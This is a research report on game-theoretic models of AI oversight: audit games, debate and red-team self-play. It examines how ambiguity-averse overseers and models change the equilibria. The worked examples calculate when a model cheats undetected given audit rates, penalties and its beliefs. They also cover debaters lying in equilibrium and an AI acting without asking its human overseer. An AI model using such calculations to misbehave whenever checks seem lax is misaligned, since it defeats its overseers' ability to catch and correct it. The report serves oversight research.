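# Ambiguity-averse players in AI oversight games: how equilibria differ from Nash in audits, debate and red-teaming

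## Oversight as a game, and what changes when probabilities are unknown

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work and correcting it where it goes wrong. The overseer may be a person, another AI system, or a team of both. Researchers often describe oversight with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They treat the overseer and the model (the AI system being overseen) as players, write down what each stands to gain or lose, and work out each player's best strategy against the other. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a single, exact and correct belief about the other's behaviour.

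A model may be unable to tell whether its overseer checks one answer in twenty or one in three, and the overseer of a newly trained model may know just as little about how often it cheats. Economists call this uncertainty about probabilities ambiguity. A player is ambiguity averse if it prefers known odds to unknown odds, all else equal. Economists have had theories of how such players behave in games since the 1990s, but the implications for AI oversight are still mostly unresolved.

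### Audits, debates and red teams

In an audit, one player does the work and the other decides whether to check it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows this set-up from the economics of crime, where Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In the paper's game, a solver responds to a prompt and may give a persuasive wrong answer instead of an honest one. An auditor then lets the answer through or has it examined. The auditor is rewarded for catching misconduct, penalised for every check, and penalised further if the checked answer turns out to be sound. The paper says a model has an "incentive" toward a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A model's "beliefs" and "preferences" in such a game can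 be just a compact description of how it acts.

In a debate, two models argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and the other, the critic, claims that some function returns a wrong value. The first model defends its code by tracing the function step by step, the critic attacks a single step that calls a software library, and the human judge only has to find out which version of the library is in use. The verdict sets a number between −1 and 1, which one debater gains and the other loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as a success only if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions, so the choice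 of equilibrium concept is part of the safety claim. They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies after seeing it.

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request into a prompt that might lead the defender into a mistake, and the defender answers it. A separate reward model scores the exchange, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Without the harmless requests, the defender could score well by refusing everything.

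### Nash equilibrium

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows how the calculation goes. Two players each lay down a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the reverse. These numbers are the payoffs, here with the matcher's first:

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
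| Matcher shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The game is zero-sum because the payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so one player wins whatever the other loses. A best response is an action whose payoff is at least as high as that of any other action, given what the opponent does. If the mismatcher always shows heads, the matcher's best response is heads. The mismatcher would then do better with tails, the matcher would switch to tails too, and the mismatcher would go back to heads, so no pair of fixed actions is stable.

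The players can instead use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability q. The matcher then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal only at q = 1/2, and the same calculation for the mismatcher also gives 1/2. So each player shows heads or tails with equal probability and expects 0. Neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

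Flipping a fair coin also guarantees the matcher an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, and no other strategy guarantees as much. More generally, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a player's equilibrium strategies are exactly the most cautious ones, meaning those with the highest guaranteed expected payoff.

Liu and colleagues use the zero-sum structure to prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender can then guarantee itself a score of 0 by always refusing, so it gets at least that much in equilibrium. If some prompt drew a reply scoring below 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues concede that training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so the theorem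 describes an end point and not the models they trained. In *MAGIC* (2026), where the attacker openly moves first, the solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is stricter because the defender must respond well to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The audit game goes round in a circle as matching pennies does, though it is not zero-sum: a check on an honest answer costs the auditor something and gives the solver nothing. If the auditor never checks, the solver cheats. If the solver always cheats, the auditor always checks, and under certain checks the solver behaves, after which the auditor has no reason to go on paying. Agarwal and colleagues derived the one mixed equilibrium. Write G for the solver's gain from cheating and L for the reward it forfeits when caught. The solver is indifferent between cheating and behaving when the auditor checks with probability

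G / L.

At any higher checking rate, the solver prefers to be honest, so this is the deterrence threshold. With G = 2 and L = 8, the threshold is a checking rate of one in four. The solver must be honest with a probability that leaves the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, so that probability depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If a catch adds R to the auditor's payoff, a check subtracts K and a false alarm subtracts a further F, the solver is honest with probability (R − K) / (R + F).

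Debate can depend even more on exact prediction. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), n models answer a question one after another. Each model's payoff depends mainly on whether the human chooses its answer, and only slightly on whether the human is right. Sornwanee proved that when there are two possible answers, the truth is slightly easier to argue for, and the models slightly prefer the human to be wrong, every model tells the truth in subgame perfect equilibrium if n is even, and every model lies if n is odd. Each model reasons backwards from the last speaker and has to be certain about every later choice. It seems unwise for an overseer to rely heavily on a prediction that one extra debater would reverse.

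### Known odds and unknown odds

The classic case against a single exact belief comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. In EconPort's version, described in *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox*, a bet on the right colour pays $100 and a bet on the wrong one pays nothing.

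Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and many of them would also rather bet on black from the known urn. No single probability p of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices, because the first implies that p is below 1/2 and the second implies that 1 − p is below 1/2, which puts p above 1/2. Risk aversion can't explain them either, since all the bets have the same two prizes, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should take the better chance of getting it. Ellsberg nonetheless held that the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" and that a simple decision rule could describe it.

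Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, uses the now common distinction between risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified probability. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability in a set is the right one, assuming the set contains it. Under misspecification, the set may not contain the right one.

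Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule for ambiguity in 1989, maxmin expected utility. The player has a set of priors C, which contains every probability distribution it takes seriously, and gives an action f the value

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where u is the player's utility and E_p the average under p. In words, the value of an action is the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set yields. The player then picks the action with the highest value. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. Other rules soften the pessimism, for example by weighting the priors instead of looking only at the worst.

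Suppose a bet pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn, and a maxmin player thinks the probability of red, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Counting utility in dollars, the expected payoff runs from $30 to $70, and the player values the bet at the minimum, $30. A bet on black wins with probability 1 − p, which also runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so it too is worth $30. The known urn is worth $50 on either colour, so the player prefers it for both bets, as people usually do. A player with a single probability for red would value the two bets on the unknown urn at $100 together, whatever that probability was, while the maxmin player values them at $60. These values depend on the width of the range, which is a judgement about the urn. Nothing in the urn's description rules out a probability of 0 or 1, and with the full range each bet is worth nothing, which seems too pessimistic for most purposes.

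Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour removes the difficulty. The chance of winning is then p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. Economists call this hedging, and it carries over to matching pennies. A matcher who believes only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.7 values heads at −0.4 and tails at −0.4, but values the fair coin at 0. The ambiguity-averse matcher therefore plays the Nash strategy, and has a better reason to than the ordinary matcher, for whom all strategies are equally good when q is exactly 1/2. (Theorists disagree about whether players do, or should, value their own coin tosses in this way.)

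### What replaces a correct belief

Outside zero-sum games, ambiguity can change what the players do. In the earlier audit game, where the threshold is one check in four, the solver might consider any checking rate from 0 to 1/2 possible. The following calculation is this report's own, not a published result. At the worst rate for the solver, 1/2, cheating gains 2 but loses an expected 4, which is 2 worse than behaving, so the solver behaves. Because the solver is honest, the auditor stops checking, and the real rate falls to 0.

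This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the solver's single belief would have to match the true audit rate of 0, and at that rate it would cheat. But the solver's set of beliefs contains the true rate, and neither player wants to change strategy. One objection is that the set also contains rates such as 1/2, which an auditor confident of the solver's honesty would never choose. A solver that recognized this would rule those rates out, be left with 0, and cheat. Economists have built equilibrium concepts on each of these intuitions, and they give opposite predictions for the same auditor and solver. Choosing between them requires deciding which test a set of beliefs should have to pass, because "correct" has no single obvious meaning for a set.

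Formenti's test is weaker than Nash's in another way. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player's beliefs can be false as long as they fit what the player observes during play. An honest solver in the audit game earns the same reward whether or not anyone checks, so if it observes only the reward, it could stay honest indefinitely without learning that the checks had stopped.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks "how robust proposals are to different equilibrium concepts or modelling assumptions" in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, also posted on a public forum on 1 August 2025 as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*. The institute also asks which solution concepts suit interactions between AI systems, and suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow where AIs can credibly commit in advance. The agenda does not list ambiguity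 aversion among its problems. The fund behind the agenda has since grown to £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and its first 60 grants include one to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris for work on the rules and information that shape AI behaviour.

No published work appears to solve an AI oversight game for an equilibrium between ambiguity-averse players. The equilibrium theory is in economics journals, and the oversight games are in the AI literature. Most conclusions about the two together therefore have to come from direct calculation.

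*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) comes closest. A designer must decide which patient attributes to show an AI that may be either aligned or hostile. The designer's "ambiguity set" contains every relation between attributes and medical need that fits the known data. In the opening example, 40% of patients need a treatment, and treating a patient earns 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not. An additional attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need, an aligned AI reveals this, and the payoff is 0.4. At worst, a hostile AI steers the treatment to the larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6. If the designer shows the AI nothing, nobody is treated and the payoff is 0, so a designer who considers only the worst case shows it nothing. However, only the designer faces ambiguity, since both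 types of AI know the truth and neither has to guess what the designer will do.

Other recent work addresses parts of this problem. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, use closed, convex sets of probabilities to establish when a regulator can keep every non-compliant AI provider out of a market and every compliant one in, but their providers maximise ordinary expected payoff. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, drop Nash equilibrium because they think models act on mistaken pictures of the world, so the beliefs in their theory are wrong rather than imprecise. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) develops audit policies that hold up under the worst of several possible equilibria, not the worst of a set of probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) belongs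 to a line of alignment research that does plan for the worst case over a set of probabilities, but for a learning agent rather than for an overseer and a model that are uncertain about each other.

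## Writing an oversight scheme as a game and stating what each player does not know

An analyst of an oversight game has to state the players, their actions and payoffs, and what each player knows when it acts. The published games discussed below have detailed actions and payoffs but much simpler assumptions about knowledge. The players either know everything that matters or share one probability for whatever they do not know.

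### The audit game in numbers

In the game of Agarwal and colleagues, let the model earn 1 if it behaves or escapes a check and −1 if the auditor catches it misbehaving, plus a bonus of 0.5 for misbehaving that it keeps either way. The bonus stands for the pull that ordinary training can exert towards, for example, a plausible wrong answer in place of an admission of ignorance. Let the auditor earn 1 for each catch and pay 0.2 for each audit, with no further penalty for a false alarm. The structure is published, but these numbers and the calculations from them are worked examples. With the model's payoff first, the game is:

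| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaves | 1, −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Model misbehaves | −0.5, 0.8 | 1.5, 0 |

If the auditor checks with probability a, the model's expected payoff from misbehaving is 1.5(1 − a) − 0.5a = 1.5 − 2a. Its payoff from behaving is always 1, so the deterrence threshold is a = 0.25. The auditor is indifferent when the model behaves with probability (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8, by the formula given earlier. In the Nash equilibrium, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers and the model behaves four-fifths of the time, so the auditor catches misbehaviour in 5% of all cases and misses it in 15%.

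A model can match the 0.8 in the equilibrium by behaving on 80% of prompts, in a pattern the auditor cannot predict. It does not have to randomize before each answer, which *Failure to Mix* (2025) suggests would be hard, since it documents how language models struggle to answer with the probabilities a prompt asks for.

### Why harsher penalties may not improve behaviour

Suppose the overseer lowers the payoff for a caught model from −1 to −3. The expected payoff from misbehaving becomes 1.5 − 4a, and the deterrence threshold falls to 0.125, so the auditor checks half as often. The model still behaves with probability 0.8, because this probability depends only on the auditor's payoffs, which have not changed. Undetected misbehaviour rises from 15% of cases to 17.5%. To improve behaviour, the overseer would have to make auditing more attractive. For example, halving the cost of an audit to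 0.1 raises the probability of good behaviour to 0.9.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is an old result about inspections, known as the "paradox of penalties". *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) presented it for criminals and police. His *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reached the same conclusion when the police and the public each lack information about the other. Becker had concluded that heavy penalties with little detection effort deter best. According to Spengler, writing on corruption, Tsebelis replied that Becker's result holds for a single decision-maker but fails in a game. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) divided the payoffs more finely, filled them in from empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

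In AI oversight, the outcome depends largely on whether the auditor can commit to an audit rate. A program that sends a random 26% of answers for review keeps doing so even when the answers are good. Under such a program, the model in the example always behaves, and a harsher penalty lets the overseer keep it honest with half the audits. The paradox arises only when the auditor adjusts its checking to its own rewards, as a trained auditor does.

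It also needs a model that plays the equilibrium closely. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment reduced inspection, but would-be offenders responded to it more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. Language models seem to behave similarly. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), several models playing an uneven version of matching pennies responded to their own payoffs, whereas in equilibrium a change in one player's payoffs should alter only the other player's mixture. So a harsher penalty would probably improve a real model's behaviour somewhat, at least until the auditor adjusted.

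### Training a model and its auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together on programming problems. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Reference tests then determined whether the program was correct. The researchers scored outcomes on their own scale, separate from the training rewards: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error.

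Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver took 75 steps of reinforcement learning with the auditor fixed, then the auditor took 75 with the solver fixed. Between rounds, a controller picked one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently scored well on the researchers' scale but still trying the others. For comparison, the researchers ran two versions with a fixed reward table and one that trained only the solver, for the same total number of steps.

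They then measured how often the solver submitted a wrong program, on 200 new problems with eight attempts at each. With changing rewards, this rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% and 60.8% in the runs with fixed rewards, and at 62.2% for the solver alone. Part of the improvement came from abstaining, mostly on problems the solver would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of problems overall. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, it submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward runs. But it abstained so often there that it scored below the original model on the researchers' scale. Each version had only one training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

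The run with the default reward table is the most relevant to the audit game because its auditor almost stopped auditing, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common enough to make auditing unprofitable, as the game predicts. That may be only part of the reason, because the solver in that run was still submitting wrong programs about 60% of the time at the end. The auditor also lost 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm but gained only 1 for a catch, so an auditor that made many mistakes had good reason to abstain anyway. When the controller rotated the same table with the others, the table rated third of the eight, almost level with the best, so keeping it fixed seems to have done more harm than the table itself.

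The solver in these runs learned from the auditor's actual behaviour over thousands of attempts. A model that meets a new overseer has much less evidence about how that overseer behaves.

### Oversight as cooperation

Oversight can fail even when the model gains nothing from misbehaving. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) start from a fixed policy that proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to "play", which carries out the action, or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. In the main version, both players receive the same reward, with a large deduction for an unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing.

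Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, when an AI gains by acting instead of asking, its choice to act cannot make the human worse off. The main condition is that the game is a potential game, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy. They also trained language models to play both roles in simulated tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw the AI in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

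Shared rewards remove the conflict, but each player still has to guess what the other will do. In one of their simulations, an unsafe action reduces the shared reward by 50, and asking and overseeing reduce it by 0.1 each. Consider a single step where the proposed action is certainly unsafe. If the AI asks and the human oversees, both get −0.2. If the AI plays and the human trusts, both get −50, but neither can do better by switching alone, because asking doesn't prevent the action if the human trusts, and overseeing doesn't prevent it if the AI plays. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. An AI that assigns a single probability h to the human overseeing should ask whenever 50h exceeds 0.1, so a probability of 0.3% is enough. A maxmin AI that considers h = 0 possible never asks, because its worst case is −50.1 if it asks and −50 if it plays.

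*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four actions and gives each player private information. The human knows her own values, and the AI knows whether its proposal is safe. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf bracket that its operator cannot see. Fetching the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and both players put the prior probability of damage at 0.30. The operator therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot does not ask, and the stack collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, she would stop it when it asked.

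In a variant that is not in Tong's paper, the operator is a maxmin player who puts the probability of damage anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.4, the worst case, the retrieval is worth 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 840 = −78, so she would stop it if asked. The robot assigns probability 0.5 to its operator having these values and expects asking to save 420 and lose 100, so it asks, and there is no accident. Ambiguity aversion prevents harm here but causes it in the previous example because the two cases differ in which player is unsure and about what.

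### What each player may not know

The unknowns in an audit fall into four groups:

| Unknown | The model may not know | The auditor may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | how often the auditor checks | how often the model misbehaves |
| Payoffs | what an audit costs | how much the model gains by misbehaving |
| Abilities | how often a check finds the fault | how well the model can hide a fault |
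| Type | whether this auditor is strict or lax | whether this model is honest or only appears so |

Different theories deal with these. In *Equilibrium for max-plus payoff* (2026), players are uncertain about one another's actions, and the equilibrium consists of beliefs that need not be ordinary probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) covers players who do not know the exact distribution of their payoffs. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, studies players who know which types their opponents might be but have no probabilities for them. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, allow several priors about any fact of the game, but their players know one another's strategies. An analyst who applies their approach to a secret audit rate therefore has to treat the rate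 as a fact about the auditor, like its budget, rather than a choice the auditor can still make.

Doubts from different groups can have the same effect on behaviour. Suppose the model knows that the auditor checks 35% of answers but thinks a check finds the fault with a probability anywhere from 1/7 to 1. The chance of being caught then lies between 0.05 and 0.35, as it would if checks were perfect but their rate could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. Mistaken verdicts also move the threshold. If an audit condemns 80% of misbehaviour and 10% of good behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues' extension for noisy verdicts puts the threshold at 0.25 / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.36.

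The auditor's uncertainty about the model's payoffs matters in a similar way. If the bonus for misbehaving might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the deterrence threshold could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. An auditor that wants to be sure of deterring the model has to plan for 0.35.

An analyst also has to state what the players observe during the game. Formenti includes this feedback in the definition of the game and shows that several kinds of equilibrium coincide if a player's own action has no effect on what it learns. The audit game fails that condition if the model observes only its reward, because the model then learns whether the auditor checked only when it misbehaves.

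### Ways to represent the doubt

Suppose the model knows that its auditor is either lax, checking 5% of answers, or strict, checking 35%. The payoff from misbehaving is 1.5 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.4 against the lax auditor and 0.8 against the strict one, and the payoff from behaving is 1. A model that considers the two auditors equally likely expects 1.1 from misbehaving, so it misbehaves. A maxmin model considers only the worst case, 0.8, so it behaves. If a model instead assigns probability p to the strict auditor, it expects 1.4 − 0.6p from misbehaving and behaves once p exceeds 2/3. At p = 2/3, the average audit rate is 0.25, which is the deterrence threshold.

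The rules below come from the economic literature. Their application to the audit game is direct calculation.

Contamination starts from one estimate, gives it weight 1 − A, and gives the remaining weight A to any other probability. A cautious player then applies maxmin to the resulting set. If the estimate is even odds and the auditor must be one of the two kinds, misbehaving is worth 1.1(1 − A) + 0.8A, which falls below 1 when A exceeds 1/3. This threshold depends heavily on what else the player thinks possible. If the auditor might check every answer, the worst payoff drops from 0.8 to −0.5, and the threshold drops to 1/16.

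A capacity replaces the probabilities themselves. It gives each event a number from 0 to 1, never gives a larger event a smaller number, and gives 1 to the event that covers everything. The numbers for an event and its opposite may add up to less than 1. To calculate Choquet expected utility, list the payoffs from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, with the events E₁, …, Eₙ that produce them. The value under a capacity v is

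Σ xᵢ [v(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) − v(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁)],

where the last term is 0 for i = 1. Each payoff thus gets the weight that its event adds to the better ones. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to "lax" and 0.3 to "strict". The missing 0.4 goes to whichever outcome is worse, so misbehaving is worth 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the model behaves. The switch comes when the number for "lax" falls to 1/3. In this case the Choquet rule agrees with a maxmin rule that lets the probability of "lax" range from 0.3 to 0.7, but some capacities match no maxmin rule, including those of players who like ambiguity.

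Another rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) states it as

α × (lowest expected utility in the set) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility in the set).

At α = 1 this is maxmin, and at α = 0 the player considers only the best case. Misbehaving is worth 0.8α + 1.4(1 − α) = 1.4 − 0.6α, which is less than 1 when α is greater than 2/3.

The smooth rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keeps every probability in play. The player works out its expected payoff under each possible probability law, transforms the result with an increasing function φ, and averages over the laws with weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, bad laws count for more than good ones. Take φ(x) = −exp(−λx) and equal weights. The model is indifferent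 when

exp(−1.4λ) + exp(−0.8λ) = 2 exp(−λ).

With y = exp(0.2λ), this becomes y⁻² + y = 2. Apart from y = 1, which means λ = 0, the only positive solution is y = (1 + √5)/2, so λ = 5 ln y ≈ 2.41. The model misbehaves when λ is below this value and behaves when λ is above it. Misbehaving is worth the same as a certain payoff of 1.06 at λ = 1 and 0.93 at λ = 5.

A player can also choose the action that minimises its largest loss. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk define the loss, under each of the player's beliefs, as the gap between the best available expected payoff and the one its action gives. Behaving loses 0.4 if the auditor is lax, and misbehaving loses 0.2 if the auditor is strict. A model that has to pick one action therefore misbehaves, whereas the maxmin model, with the same doubts, behaves. If the model can randomise, it misbehaves with probability m such that 0.4(1 − m) = 0.2m, which gives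 m = 2/3 and a largest loss of about 0.13.

Regret is traditionally measured by comparing payoffs once everything is known, including whether the auditor checked this particular answer. Behaving well then means missing a bonus of 0.5 if there was no check, and misbehaving means losing 1.5 if there was one. The model minimizes its largest expected regret by misbehaving with probability 1/4. "Minimax regret" could refer to either result unless the analyst says when the player measures regret.

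*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) defines an equilibrium in which each player best-responds to the others under a prior that maximizes its own expected regret. In the paper's example, a defender and an attacker choose between a mountain route and a valley without knowing whether a storm will hit the mountain. The defender acts as if calm weather had probability 0.71 and the attacker as if it had probability 0.41, although they have the same information. In the audit example, the corresponding prior gives the strict auditor probability 2/3, which makes the model indifferent.

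The table collects the results for a model unsure whether the rate is 0.05 or 0.35:

| Rule | What the analyst has to supply | When the model behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | one probability | if "strict" has probability above 2/3 |
| Maxmin | the set of rates | always |
| Contamination of even odds | an estimate and A | if A is above 1/3 |
| Choquet | a capacity | if "lax" has capacity below 1/3 |
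| Mix of worst and best | the set and α | if α is above 2/3 |
| Smooth | the set, its weights and λ | if λ is above about 2.41 |
| Smallest maximum loss | the set of rates | one time in three |

### Choosing a rule and the width of the set

Contamination suits an analyst who has a decent estimate and a specific reason to distrust it. For example, audit logs might show an audit rate of 20%, but the overseer may have changed its procedure since then. Capacities are more flexible and apply directly to beliefs about an opponent, but specifying one takes many more numbers. An unrestricted capacity over ten possible audit rates takes 1,022 numbers, compared with nine for a probability distribution.

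*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* favours the mix of worst and best cases because it needs only the set, without weights or penalties on its members. However, this mix ignores everything between the extremes. Adding a third possible rate of 0.20 to the example leaves the switch at α = 2/3. Under the smooth rule, with equal weights on the three rates, the switch moves from λ = 2.41 to about 3.6. The smooth rule therefore suits a model with evidence about intermediate rates.

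Klibanoff and colleagues say a main advantage of their model is that it separates ambiguity, which lies in the player's beliefs, from the player's attitude to it. Epstein disputed this with thought experiments in 2010, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replied that the model handles them naturally. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk object that the smooth rule requires a very detailed understanding of how to weight the priors, which a player facing ambiguity may lack. Another practical drawback is that λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff in the audit game were ten times as large, the switch would come at 0.24, while α would stay at 2/3.

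The argument for minimising loss is that maxmin can be far too cautious. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk give the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs, and that shut down if they follow maxmin. Nehama objects instead that maxmin often gives a player no way to choose. If two people are trying to meet and either might miss the other wherever they go, every location has the same worst outcome. Nehama's rule breaks such ties by the best outcome. In Overman and Bayati's game, when asking carries no penalty, a maxmin AI that thinks the human might not be watching is indifferent between asking and playing, and under Nehama's rule it asks. With a penalty of just 0.1 for asking, the worst cases are no longer tied and the AI doesn't ask. Minimising loss handles that case better, because the AI risks a loss of almost 50 by not asking and only 0.1 by asking.

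Minimising loss is therefore an attractive default for an overseer's own decisions when nobody can defend a set of weights, and maxmin is a sensible choice when the worst case is catastrophic. The only good reason to pick a rule for predicting what a model will do is that it fits the model's behaviour.

The width of the set often matters more than the decision rule. The set can come from expert judgement or from data. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk suggest taking its bounds from the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios that experts provide. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give foundations for a version of the smooth rule in which the set is a statistical model and the player believes that enough observations would reveal the true distribution. On that view, the set should shrink as evidence accumulates. If a model has seen the auditor check 20 of 100 answers,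 the conventional 95% interval for the audit rate is roughly 0.12 to 0.28. After 80 checks in 400 answers, the interval is 0.16 to 0.24, which is entirely below the threshold. A maxmin model using these intervals would therefore behave after the shorter record but misbehave after the longer one.

An overseer can choose the width of its own set but must infer the width of the model's set from the model's behaviour, which does not separate width from attitude very well. If the possible rates run from 0.2 − w to 0.2 + w, a model following the mixed rule behaves when w(2α − 1) exceeds 0.05. A fairly cautious model with a wide set can therefore act like a very cautious one with a narrow set. Varying the stated range of rates while holding the payoffs fixed would help distinguish them.

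Such a test would also have to rule out miscalculation. A model that cannot work out the value of misbehaving from a known audit rate may look ambiguity averse or ambiguity seeking by accident. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models followed the incentives almost perfectly when the prompt listed each action's expected payoff, but chose truthful reports much less often when they had to work out the best action from a description of the audit policy.

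If no width is clearly right for the range around an estimate, the analyst can report the width at which the answer changes. In a maxmin model with an estimate of 0.20, the answer changes when the range extends 0.05 on either side of the estimate.

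## Are AI models and human overseers ambiguity averse, and should they be?

Theories of ambiguity describe how a cautious player would act, but they don't show whether a particular player is cautious. Several research groups have given language models versions of Ellsberg's urn problem, and most of the models preferred the urn with known odds almost every time. These answers may not reflect an attitude to unknown odds, however, or predict how a model would treat an auditor.

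### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. In a typical prompt, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, another held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and drawing red from the chosen urn won $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, far more often than people usually do. Qwen3-8B chose erratically, and one Olmo3 model's choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

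The result is surprising because Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, came close to maximising expected value when the odds were known. When it reasoned before answering, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger than the sure sum. It also showed little aversion to losses. A general aversion to gambles therefore can't explain its preference for the known urn.

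However, a pessimistic guess could also explain why a model chooses the known urn. The sample prompt pays only on red, so a model that puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at 45% would choose the known one. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the questions from Ellsberg's paper that ask about red and then about black. No single guess can explain preferring the known urn for both colors. They collected 100 responses each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and all 400 showed this preference, as people usually do.

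Even this doesn't measure how strong the aversion is. An indifferent model loses nothing by always choosing the known urn, and a slightly averse model would choose it as consistently as a strongly averse one. A better test would gradually lower the share of red balls in the known urn. A maxmin model that thinks the unknown urn's chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7 should prefer the known urn until fewer than 15 of its 50 balls are red. A model with a range of 0.48 to 0.52 should switch once fewer than 24 are red, although both models would choose the known urn every time in the original test.

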